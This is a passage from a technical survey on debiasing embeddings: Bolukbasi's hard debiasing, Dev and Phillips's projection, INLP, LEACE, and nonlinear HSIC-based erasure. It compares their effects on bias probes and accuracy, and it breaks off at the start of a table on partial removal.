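Only a small share of words are gendered by definition, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed those and neutralised everything else. They began with 26,377 frequent lower-case words and phrases, and picked out those whose dictionary definition contained a word such as "female", "man" or "sister". They then checked the results by hand, because the definition of a word such as "mating" can mention gender without the word itself being gendered. They treated doubtful cases as neutral, including all words for clothing. This left 218 gender-specific words,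 from "he" and "her" to "ballerina".

They trained a linear support vector classifier on these labels and used it to find more gendered words among the 3 million words and phrases in the embedding, which brought the list to 6,449. Its accuracy was well over 99%, but so few words are gendered that a classifier that labeled every word neutral would score 99.2%. The F-score, which combines the share of flagged words that are truly gendered with the share of gendered words that get flagged, was 0.627. If those two shares were equal, more than a third of the flagged words would be wrongly flagged and more than a third of the gendered words would be missed.

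In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" on the extended list. They then used the list to hard-debias word2vec embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and counted how many strongly gendered analogies remained. Only 16.5% of the appropriate analogies remained, compared with 80.0% of the biased ones, which is nearly the opposite of what debiasing is meant to do. They attribute this result to the list rather than the projection.

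Their alternative needs no labelled word list. It computes one direction from definitional pairs such as man–woman and another from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife, and neutralises a word only if its component along the second direction is larger than its component along the first. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. The second direction comes from biased analogies much like those in the test, so the rule may work less well on new ones.

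Anyone who repeats the 2016 method should also check which word list they have. The code that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues released comes with a list of 1,441 gender-specific words, about 5,000 fewer than in the paper.

*BioPro* (2025), a method for image captioning, uses a threshold instead of a word list to choose what to project. It applies full projection only to samples whose gender component is below the threshold, on the assumption that a larger component is there for a good reason. This assumption would often fail for words, since a strong stereotype can also give a neutral word a large component.

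### Projecting every word

Dev and Phillips avoid the problem by removing the whole component along b from every word vector, including those for "she" and "he", without equalising or renormalising. Their version is fully automatic once b is known. It reduces a 300-dimensional embedding to 299 dimensions, which they expected to affect its quality little.

After this edit, the vectors for "man" and "woman" are close together but not identical. Dev and Phillips see this as an advantage, because "man" has senses that "woman" lacks and the projection preserves them. However, the edit also removes gender from words whose meaning includes it. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that projecting every vector can break analogies such as king : queen :: man : woman.

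### The original evidence

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested hard debiasing by generating word pairs analogous to she–he and asking ten crowd workers to judge each one. A majority of the workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it, while the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to …" with "nurse", and the edited one completed it with "physician".

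The number of stereotyped analogies fell from 29 to 9. Each of the remaining nine contains at least one of the 218 seed words, which the procedure exempts, as in hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper. This is because the test looks for pairs whose difference is parallel to she − he. Once "she" and "he" are equalised, their difference lies along b, while the difference between two neutralised words is at right angles to b, so such a pair scores zero. The improvement therefore mostly confirms that the subtraction worked as designed.

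The embedding's quality hardly changed. Scores on two benchmarks that compare word similarities with human ratings went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. Accuracy on the MSR analogies, a set of about 8,000 questions on grammatical forms, stayed at 57.0%.

Dev and Phillips compared hard debiasing with their own projection on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. They used WEAT, the profession-ranking correlations described above, and a test that completes analogies such as "man is to woman as doctor is to …" and counts how often the answer is a synonym or plural of the same occupation. Higher scores are better in every row except WEAT, where the ideal is zero.

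| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Projection, direction from word pairs | Projection, direction from names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession rankings, gendered words | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| Profession rankings, names | 0.832 | 0.968 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| Occupation analogies | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.283 | 0.291 |
| WEAT, career and family | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.233 | 1.219 |
| WordSimilarity-353 | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.627 | 0.629 |
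| SimLex-999 | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Google Analogy | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.565 | 0.584 |

Projection beat hard debiasing on all four bias tests when the direction came from names, though by only 0.002 on WEAT. When the direction came from word pairs, projection did better on two tests and slightly worse on the other two. The largest gain, on occupation analogies, is partly a consequence of the method. When the vectors for "man" and "woman" are nearly the same, subtracting one from "doctor" and adding the other gives a vector close to "doctor", whose nearest neighbours are often its synonyms.

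WEAT fell by only about a quarter under either method. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found a similar pattern in GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings. Removing the first principal component of the gendered pairs brought the average size of neutral words' components along the gender direction close to zero, but WEAT fell more slowly and less consistently. The near-zero average is almost guaranteed, since the edit removes what that average measures. WEAT compares words with other words, so it also picks up associations outside the gender direction.

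### Why the two papers disagree about cost

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that hard debiasing, which spares gendered words, caused no loss of analogy accuracy, whereas Dev and Phillips found that removing the component from all words lowered accuracy from 0.623 to 0.565. Hard debiasing scored 0.561 in Dev and Phillips's own test, so sparing gendered words does not seem to explain the difference between the two findings.

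The benchmarks explain part of the difference. The MSR questions are purely grammatical, so losing gender should hardly affect them. The Google set also includes questions about meaning, some with pairs like brother–sister, which an embedding without gender can't solve. However, *WordRep* (Gao, Bian and Liu, 2014) lists only 506 man–woman questions among the Google set's 19,544. Even if the original embedding had answered all of them correctly and the edited one none, accuracy would have fallen by only 2.6 points, so more than half of the loss must come from something else.

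Later papers repeated the test on the same type of embedding, 300-dimensional GloVe trained on Wikipedia, and found much smaller drops in accuracy. In *Double-Hard Debias*, accuracy on the Google set was 70.8% originally, 70.6% after hard debiasing and 69.8% after debiasing every word. The corresponding figures for the MSR set were 54.2%, 54.0% and 53.9%. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that accuracy on the Google set rose slightly after hard debiasing, from 70.3% to 70.7%.

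Debiasing every word lowered accuracy by one point, much less than the 2.6 points that the gender questions could account for. Most of the loss was on the questions about meaning, where accuracy fell from 80.5% to 78.6%, or about 170 fewer correct answers.

So the larger loss probably comes from Dev and Phillips's set-up. Their vocabulary had 100,000 words, compared with about 323,000 in the two later papers, and their baseline was lower. Their formula for the equalise step also differs from the original, which could have hurt their version of hard debiasing. That version lost 10 points on WordSimilarity-353, while *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* found no loss on the same benchmark. The different formula cannot explain the fall under plain projection, which has no equalise step. Renormalising is also an unlikely cause, since *Double-Hard Debias* left it out and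 still found only a small loss. On present evidence, removing one gender direction from a good 300-dimensional embedding lowers analogy accuracy by about a point or less.

### Selected words or all words in a classifier

The choice of whether to spare gendered words matters more in an application. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained neural networks to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. They used 397,340 biographies from the web, 28 occupations and 100-dimensional GloVe vectors that stayed fixed during training. The true-positive-rate gap below is the absolute difference between the rates for women and men, averaged over the occupations. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe that predicts the person's gender from the network's final internal representation.

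| Input | Occupation accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Hard debiasing, gendered words spared | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Hard debiasing, every word | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |

The standard method made the classifier less fair. Prost and colleagues traced this to the neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography. In the original embedding, these words have small, erratic gender components that add up to noise and obscure the signal from the few gendered words, like "she" and "Mr". The gender component clearly separates women from men when averaged over the gendered words alone, but barely does so when averaged over a whole biography. Neutralising the other words removes the noise and gives the network a clearer signal of the person's gender.

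Treating every word as neutral narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. This version still equalised the pairs, so "she" and "he" had the same vector, and this equalising was essential. When Prost and colleagues projected every word without equalising, which is close to Dev and Phillips's method, the gap was 0.103, wider than with the unedited vectors. Equalising without projecting gave 0.080. Projection alone leaves "she" and "he" with different vectors, and a neural network can use any consistent difference to tell them apart. The results table doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.01 may not mean much, but the difference between 0.119 and 0.069 is more convincing.

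Results are more mixed for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Biased systems do better when "he" refers to the physician than when "she" does. *Double-Hard Debias* measured the gap in F1 score, a measure of accuracy, between sentences that fit such stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. On one type of sentence, the gap was about 29 points with the original vectors, 20 when gendered words were left unedited and 10 when every word was edited. On a second type, where the grammar gives more clues, the gaps were 15.2, 2.3 and 3.6 respectively, so leaving gendered words unedited worked slightly better. F1 on ordinary text stayed within half a point of the original 66.5.

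Editing every word and equalising the gendered pairs is the sensible default for a classifier whose task doesn't depend on gender. Leaving gendered words unedited makes more sense when the system has to use gender correctly, as in translation or text generation.

### When projection amounts to training on unbiased text

These experiments test particular embeddings, but Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection gives the same result as training on a corpus with no bias towards either member of the chosen pairs.

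The proof starts from a table M with a row and a column for every word, where the entry M(w, x) measures how strongly w and x occur together in the text. GloVe and the common version of word2vec implicitly factorise such a table. They give each word a word vector w and a context vector w_c, chosen so that w·x_c approximates M(w, x). Users normally keep only the word vectors.

Let S be a set of pairs such as (man, woman). A word w is unbiased with respect to S if M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S. "Door" is unbiased in this sense if it occurs with "man" exactly as strongly as with "woman". The theorem says that projection makes every word outside the pairs unbiased, provided that:

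1. the factorisation is exact, so that w·x_c = M(w, x) with no error
2. each context vector is the same multiple λ of the corresponding word vector, x_c = λx
3. nobody has normalised the vectors before the edit
4. the bias subspace is the span of all the pair differences x − y.

The argument is short. By the first two conditions,

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w·(x_c − y_c) = λ w·(x − y).

Projection makes w orthogonal to the subspace, which contains x − y by the fourth condition. The right-hand side is then zero for every pair, so the edited vectors correspond to a table in which the two entries are equal.

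The third condition conflicts with standard hard debiasing, which first scales every vector to length 1. If w is orthogonal to the difference between the scaled vectors, then w·x/‖x‖ = w·y/‖y‖. The unscaled products w·x and w·y are equal only if x and y had the same length (or if both products are zero), and length varies with word frequency. Renormalising afterwards does less harm because it multiplies w by a constant, so a difference of zero remains zero, although the other entries in that word's row change.

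The fourth condition rules out the usual single direction. In the earlier example, the pair differences (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) have the top principal component b = (0, 1). Removing b turns the word vector (0.5, 0.3) into (0.5, 0), which has dot products of 0.3 and −0.3 with the two differences, so the word is still biased with respect to both pairs, in opposite directions. To satisfy the theorem, the edit would have to remove the span of both differences, which here is the entire two-dimensional space. With ten pairs in 300 dimensions, the edit would have to remove up to ten dimensions, including whatever is specific to gal–guy or Mary–John.

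The first condition never holds exactly, because 300 numbers per word cannot reproduce a table with many thousands of columns. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the discrepancy for gender by comparing each word's gender association in the Wikipedia text with that in a word2vec embedding. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength was nearly the same, 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450, and for "nurse" from 0.190 to 1.047. The average rose more, from 0.231 to 0.522, for 164 words from appropriate analogies, such as "queen". The comparison depends on estimated constants, but it suggests that the embedding exaggerates gender in both stereotyped words and words that are gendered by definition, and changes most other words little.

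Even when every condition is met, the guarantee has two limits. First, the definition does not distinguish stereotypes from meaning, so in the equivalent unbiased corpus "king" would occur with "man" and "woman" equally strongly, unless it belongs to one of the pairs. Second, the guarantee covers only the pairs in S. A word that is unbiased with respect to man–woman may still be biased with respect to policeman–policewoman, because the two pairs' difference vectors need not be parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this is why Gonen and Goldberg could still sort debiased words into male and female clusters.

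## Testing what group information remains and removing further directions

After hard debiasing, a neutral word has no component along b, but the other 299 dimensions may still contain information about its original gender bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this on the Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and picked the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, 500 towards "he" and 500 towards "she". They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance alone, to split the words into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. Random clusters would score about 50%.

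Gonen and Goldberg also trained a support vector classifier with a curved boundary on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It classified 88.88% of them correctly using the debiased vectors, compared with 98.25% using the original vectors. They repeated the clustering and classification tests on a GloVe embedding whose training objective concentrates gender in one coordinate, which users can then drop. Clustering accuracy was 85.6% and classifier accuracy was 96.53%, so the problem also occurs when debiasing is built into training.

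### Why neighbours keep the old association

Hard debiasing makes "nurse" equally close to "she" and "he", but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg measured this effect by finding each word's nearest neighbours in the debiased embedding and computing the share that had leaned male before debiasing. Across the vocabulary, this share had a correlation of 0.686 with the word's original component along the gender direction, compared with 0.741 when the neighbours came from the original embedding. For professions alone, the correlation fell from 0.747 to 0.606 after debiasing.

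This is compatible with a component of exactly zero along b. The dot product of two words splits into two terms,

x·y = (x·b)(y·b) + (the dot product of the parts orthogonal to b),

and the projection deletes only the first. Two occupations that each have the average component of 0.08 lose 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of their similarity. Even two words with components of 0.3 lose only 0.09. Most words therefore keep most of their neighbours, and those neighbours mostly leaned the same way.

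Some of this remaining information reflects differences in topic rather than harmful stereotypes. The most female-leaning words in the test included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning ones included "rookie" and "training_camp". An algorithm that separates words about clothing and family from words about sport would score well, and few people would want an embedding that can't tell these topics apart. The practical danger is that a résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could learn from a few stereotyped words to prefer men and extend that preference to similar words. Gonen and Goldberg argue that it would have plenty of cues to learn from even after debiasing.

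### Whether more word pairs would help

One reply, which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, is that the projection covered too few gendered pairs to remove all gender information.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested how much gender information remains after removing the directions of ten word pairs. They labelled words in a GloVe embedding by their component along he–she and tried to recover the labels with a linear classifier. The classifier was 100% accurate before any directions were removed, and still 80.7% accurate after they removed the difference vectors of all ten pairs from the 2016 paper. Removing ten directions learned from the labelled words reduced its accuracy to 54.4%. So the reply is right that one direction from word pairs misses a lot, but adding the other pairs' directions captures only part of what it misses.

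### A procedure for testing an edited embedding

A useful test has to be one that the edit could fail:

1. Divide the labelled examples into three parts, one to estimate the directions, one to train the probes and one to test them. All the records of one person belong in the same part.
2. Work out the chance baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.
3. Train a new linear probe on the edited embeddings. A probe trained before the edit may fail merely because it relied on the direction that is now gone.
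4. Train several kinds of nonlinear probe, restart each a few times and report the most accurate.
5. Cluster the edited embeddings without labels and compare the clusters with the groups.
6. Train the downstream model on the edited embeddings and measure the group gap in its decisions.

Testing on held-out data is essential because some methods guarantee a chance result on the data used to fit them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that such a result is no evidence about new data. Accuracy also has to be compared with the share of the largest group. In the version of the Bias in Bios biographies used by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, 53.7% of the people are men, so a probe with 54% accuracy is barely better than always guessing "man".

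The tests can disagree because clustering finds a group difference only if it is among the largest differences in the data, whereas a trained probe can detect a much smaller one. Weak probes also make an edit look more effective than it is. Simai and colleagues use a neural network with five hidden layers because the single-layer network common in earlier studies would underestimate what remains. If a probe scores above the baseline, group information remains, but one probe's failure to find any doesn't rule it out.

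### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues learned their directions with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For two groups, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute, and call its weight vector w.
2. Set b = w/‖w‖ and replace every embedding x by x − (x·b)b. The edited embeddings lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which w gives a score of zero, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.
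3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings. It has to find a direction orthogonal to all the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than the chance baseline.

Each round removes one dimension. The final edit is a single projection that removes all the collected directions, and applying it to new embeddings doesn't require their labels.

On the GloVe words, 35 rounds reduced the linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. The V-measure, which scores how well two k-means clusters match the gender labels, fell from 100% to 0.31%, and associations were no longer significant in three WEAT tests with men's and women's names. But a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the labels with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector classifier with a curved boundary, the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so Ravfogel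 and colleagues would have missed the remaining gender information if they had tried only that classifier.

The result of the neighbour test also changed little. The correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours was 0.852 before debiasing and 0.734 after. Ravfogel and colleagues caution against reading all of this as bias. "Chemist" may count as male by its neighbours simply because it is close to other scientific words, which originally leaned male.

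They also applied INLP to predicting professions from about 393,000 biographies, a task much like the one Prost and colleagues used. The gap below is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between men's and women's true-positive rates.

| Representation of the biography | Rounds of INLP | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
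| Sum of FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

The gap fell by about half for the two kinds of embedding, but accuracy also fell by five to six percentage points. For BERT, INLP removed 300 of 768 dimensions. It seems unlikely that all of them were related to gender, and later work showed that removing far fewer is enough to prevent a linear probe from predicting it.

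### Why equal group means defeat a linear probe

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that, after an edit, a linear probe can predict group membership no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. "No better" means that the probe cannot achieve a lower average loss under any loss function that is convex in its score, including those that logistic regression and linear support vector classifiers minimise.

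The proof in one direction takes a few lines. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average embeddings of the two groups, and let the probe give each person the score w·x + c. The average scores of the groups are

w·μ₁ + c and w·μ₀ + c.

If μ₁ = μ₀, the probe's average score is the same number, m, in both groups. For a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality). Giving everyone the score m, which does not depend on the embedding, therefore results in an average loss no higher than the probe's.

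Now suppose that the means differ. Logistic regression can start from the best constant guess, which gives everyone the probability p, the share of people in group 1. At that point, the slope of the average loss with respect to w is

p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁).

Since μ₁ − μ₀ is not zero, moving w slightly in that direction lowers the loss. The probe therefore beats the constant guess, so the embedding still contains linear information about the group.

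For a binary attribute, one projection can therefore be enough, because fully removing the direction μ₁ − μ₀ makes the two group averages equal. INLP needs more rounds because it removes a classifier's direction instead. In the earlier example, this left 51% of the difference between the averages, which the next classifier could use.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared a single projection along the mean difference with 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP achieved better WEAT scores, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that it removes subtler bias, partly because most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed. Removing an attribute with k groups requires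 at most k − 1 directions. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 parts of speech from a language model's embeddings, their method used 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP used 360 and still left a linear classifier performing above the baseline.

Groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. Suppose that after the projection one coordinate is −1 or 1 for women and −3 or 3 for men, with each value equally common. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression gives everyone the same probability, but a nonlinear rule that uses the coordinate's absolute value identifies every man. Selecting everyone above 2 is also unfair, because it selects half of the men and none of the women. Belrose and colleagues describe their condition as equivalent to statistical parity, but they define parity by the average score of a linear model, so a hiring tool that takes the highest scorers can still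 select the groups at different rates.

### Removing the mean difference with the least change

Many edits can equalise the means, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new vectors. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the embeddings by subtracting their average and rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated.
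2. Project out the difference between the group means in the whitened space.
3. Reverse the whitening.

For two groups, this amounts to a small change in the usual formula. Let μ be the average of all embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which holds the variances and covariances of the coordinates. If Σ has an inverse, then

x' = x − (a·(x − μ))b, where a = Σ⁻¹b / (b·Σ⁻¹b)

and b again points along the mean difference. Ordinary projection uses b both to measure the component and to subtract it. LEACE subtracts along b but measures with a, which points the same way as the weights of linear discriminant analysis. The component along b partly reflects other properties that happen to correlate with it, and measuring with a leaves those properties in place.

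Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points. One group has the embeddings (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the other has (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so b = (0, 1). Ordinary projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which changes the points by a mean squared distance of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. But the second coordinate also contains a copy of the first, which is unrelated to the group. Here a = (−1, 1), so LEACE subtracts only the difference between the two coordinates from the second coordinate. The points become (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in both groups, and the mean squared change is 1.

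Despite this advantage, LEACE is less stable than ordinary projection because it can lengthen a centred vector, which ordinary projection never does. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers grew without limit. They stopped this growth by blending the LEACE edit with an ordinary projection.

After LEACE was applied to BERT embeddings of the biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. The profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the same edited embeddings, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement in fairness. Anyone who trains a new model on edited embeddings should expect results like those of the refitted classifier.

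### Gender within a single profession

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average over everyone, while the true-positive rate compares women and men within one profession. Women and men can have the same average embedding overall while female and male nurses have different averages. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed this problem, so in their fairness experiments each round of INLP trained its gender classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession.

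He and colleagues proved that no edit can fully solve both problems when the protected attribute is associated with the task. Consider a medical diagnosis and two groups of patients. Suppose that an edit equalises the groups within each diagnosis, so that everyone with the disease has the average embedding m₁ and everyone without it has m₀, whichever group they belong to. If the disease affects a share π₁ of one group and π₀ of the other, the groups' overall averages differ by

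(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

This is zero only if the disease is equally common in both groups or if m₁ = m₀, and when m₁ = m₀ a linear model can no longer detect the disease. If the rates differ, an edit that equalises the overall averages must therefore either remove the linear signal for the disease or leave a difference between the groups within at least one diagnosis.

He and colleagues' measurements support this. They applied LEACE to four vision models' embeddings of face images, using 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to hide. In every model, the hidden attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label. They found the same in chest X-rays that a hospital might share for detecting a collapsed lung, where the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. Probes within each diagnosis could still detect the tube, even though a probe on the whole collection did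 worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which would normally suggest that the edit had worked. Step 4 of the test procedure should therefore include probes trained separately within each occupation, diagnosis or other task label.

### Several directions in image embeddings

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* brings INLP to image-text models. Its method, subspace projection debiasing, removes r learned directions u₁, …, u_r and then adds a neutral component back:

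x' = x − Σⱼ (x·uⱼ)uⱼ + Σⱼ (n·uⱼ)uⱼ

Here n is the average embedding of the images whose group a separate classifier is least sure about. Every image receives the same addition, so all images have identical components along the removed directions. A linear probe can absorb the addition into its constant term, so the addition restores no linear information about the group. It does change the cosine similarities that the model uses to match images with captions.

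After removing directions for the attribute from CLIP embeddings of FairFace, a collection of labelled faces, the study trains linear probes on the embeddings to measure what group information remains.

| Attribute | Original probe accuracy | 1 direction removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 94.7% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 50.0% |
| Race (7 groups) | 71.4% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
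| Age (9 groups) | 60.2% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* concludes from the first removal that the attributes are spread over several directions. This must be true for race and age, since seven groups can require six directions and nine can require eight. The gender result may be due more to INLP, which removes a classifier's direction instead of the mean difference. The last column is also a lenient baseline, because the largest group can be much bigger than an equal share. The age probe levels off near 30% and may only be predicting the most common age group.

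Removing ten race directions also lowered a gender probe's score from 94.7% to 68.3%, so the projection was removing much more than race. The study therefore used five directions in its applications.

The effect on results was smaller than the probes suggest. With CLIP ViT-B/32, the average gap between two demographic groups in how often the model assigned each occupation fell from 11.6 to 9.9 points, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. In image search, a measure of how far the top 100 results depart from the collection's gender balance fell from 0.172 to 0.070, and the correct picture came first 59.7% of the time, up from 58.9%. The gender-balance measure varied widely over repeated runs, with standard deviations of 0.099 and 0.057.

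Adding the neutral component raised classification accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points in the three models tested and left the group gap almost unchanged. The gain is modest, but adding one fixed vector takes little compute.

### Removing nonlinear information

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the embedding is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Two methods from 2026 still attempt this, going beyond projection by replacing each embedding with the output of a trained neural network.

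Both rely on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which measures any kind of statistical dependence. For n people, let K be the matrix of similarities between their embeddings and L the matrix of similarities between their group labels. The estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n²,

where H centres the matrices and the trace is the sum of the diagonal. The value is high if people with similar embeddings tend to belong to the same group. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true value for the whole population is zero only if the embedding and the group are independent, in which case no probe of any kind can beat the baseline.

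*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, a method that alternates between two steps. First it trains a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the protected attribute while keeping the output dependent on the original embedding and, if available, on the task labels. Then it recombines the output into features that correlate strongly with the information worth keeping and not at all with the attribute. These features become the input for the next round.

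Akbari and colleagues tested the outputs with several nonlinear probes and reported the most accurate. In their main tests on three datasets, the best earlier method left the probes between 8 and 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought them close to chance. The loss of task accuracy depended on the embedding and on whether Obliviator used task labels. With task labels and embeddings from the language model DeepSeek, profession accuracy fell only mildly. Without task labels, it fell more, especially towards the end of the process. The loss also grew when the sample was skewed, for example when 80% of the happy tweets but 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English.

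Simai and colleagues use a simpler objective. One network turns the embedding x into a code z, and a second network tries to reconstruct x from z and the group label c. Training minimises

(reconstruction error) + λ × HSIC(z, c).

The second network receives the group label separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. A larger λ removes more group information but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The method uses no task labels.

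After the new method edited BERT embeddings of the biographies, a nonlinear probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, close to the baseline of 53.7%. Profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 80.5% on the unedited embeddings. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was about 61% with task labels and 56% without. The new method also did better than Obliviator on embeddings from three other language models. With DeepSeek, its profession accuracy was 76.3% at about 57% gender accuracy, while the two versions of Obliviator reached roughly 50% to 70%.

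Simai and colleagues then tried other probes, including on two sets of tweets where the attribute is race, inferred from dialect.

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, tweets labelled by whether they mention a user | Race, tweets labelled by sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the largest group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector classifier, curved boundary | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
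| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The nearest-neighbour probe found about 7 points of race information in the first set of tweets, most of which the neural network missed.

A permutation test checks more directly whether the codes are independent of race, by comparing the HSIC between codes and group labels with the values obtained after shuffling the labels 500 times. If the codes were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance. With samples of 1,000 tweets, none of the 20 tests rejected it in either set. With 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 did in the first set and 10 of 20 in the second. The codes still contain some information about race, although far less than the original BERT embeddings, for which every test rejected independence even with 1,000 tweets.

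For sentiment classification, Simai and colleagues plotted accuracy against two gaps between the dialect groups, in how often the classifier predicts each sentiment and in true-positive rates. At a prediction gap of about 0.03, their method reached roughly 69% accuracy, compared with 67% for Obliviator with task labels and 60% without them. At a true-positive-rate gap of about 0.04, their method reached roughly 70%, while Obliviator without task labels barely reached 60%. Obliviator with task labels never got the gap that low. Always guessing "happy" would score 54.6%, the share of tweets that are happy, so Obliviator without task labels kept little of the useful signal at these gaps.

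The formal guarantee is stronger than the one for LEACE but depends on conditions that training may not meet. If the code is fully independent of the group and the second network reconstructs every embedding perfectly, no probe can recover the group and the code keeps as much other information as possible. The proof assumes that everything in the embedding besides the protected attribute is independent of it. In the biographies, profession is associated with gender, so this assumption can't hold exactly. As Simai and colleagues increased such an association in a simulation, probes stayed at chance, but the method lost more and more of the associated feature.

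LEACE and ordinary projection return vectors in the original space, so existing models can often still use them. The new codes have 512 numbers with no fixed relation to the old coordinates, so every downstream model needs retraining, and a search engine can't compare the codes with captions or queries embedded in the original space.

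## Removing a fraction of the component with a scaling weight

Partial removal deliberately leaves some group information in the embedding. The simplest version uses the general formula x' = x − θ(x·b)b with θ between 0 and 1. Sugino and Itoh added this weight to hard debiasing because they consider the definition of bias subjective and want users to decide how much to remove. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) had already proposed a similar setting for tabular data, from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair), because full repair is likely to make a classifier less accurate.

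### Components, group gaps and similarities

The edit multiplies every embedding's component along b by 1 − θ and leaves everything orthogonal to b unchanged. It does the same to the gap between group averages. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the average embeddings of two groups. Because the edit is linear, it turns δ into

δ' = δ − θ(δ·b)b.

If b is the direction of the mean difference, δ lies entirely along b and the whole gap shrinks to (1 − θ)δ. If b comes from word pairs or a classifier, only the part of the gap along b shrinks. In the earlier example, where the classifier's direction had a cosine of 0.86 with the mean difference, full removal left 51% of the gap, and removal with θ = 0.5 leaves 67%.

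Similarities change faster than components. If the edit applies to both x and y, then

x'·y' = x·y − θ(2 − θ)(x·b)(y·b),

so the part of the dot product that comes from b shrinks to (1 − θ)² of its original size. That leaves 25% at θ = 0.5 and 4% at θ = 0.8. If a search engine edits its queries but not its stored pages, 50% and 20% remain.

The vectors for nurse, (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), and engineer, (−0.36, 0.48, 0.80), with b = (1, 0, 0), show both effects:

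| θ | Nurse along b | Engineer along b | Gap along b | Dot product | Cosine |
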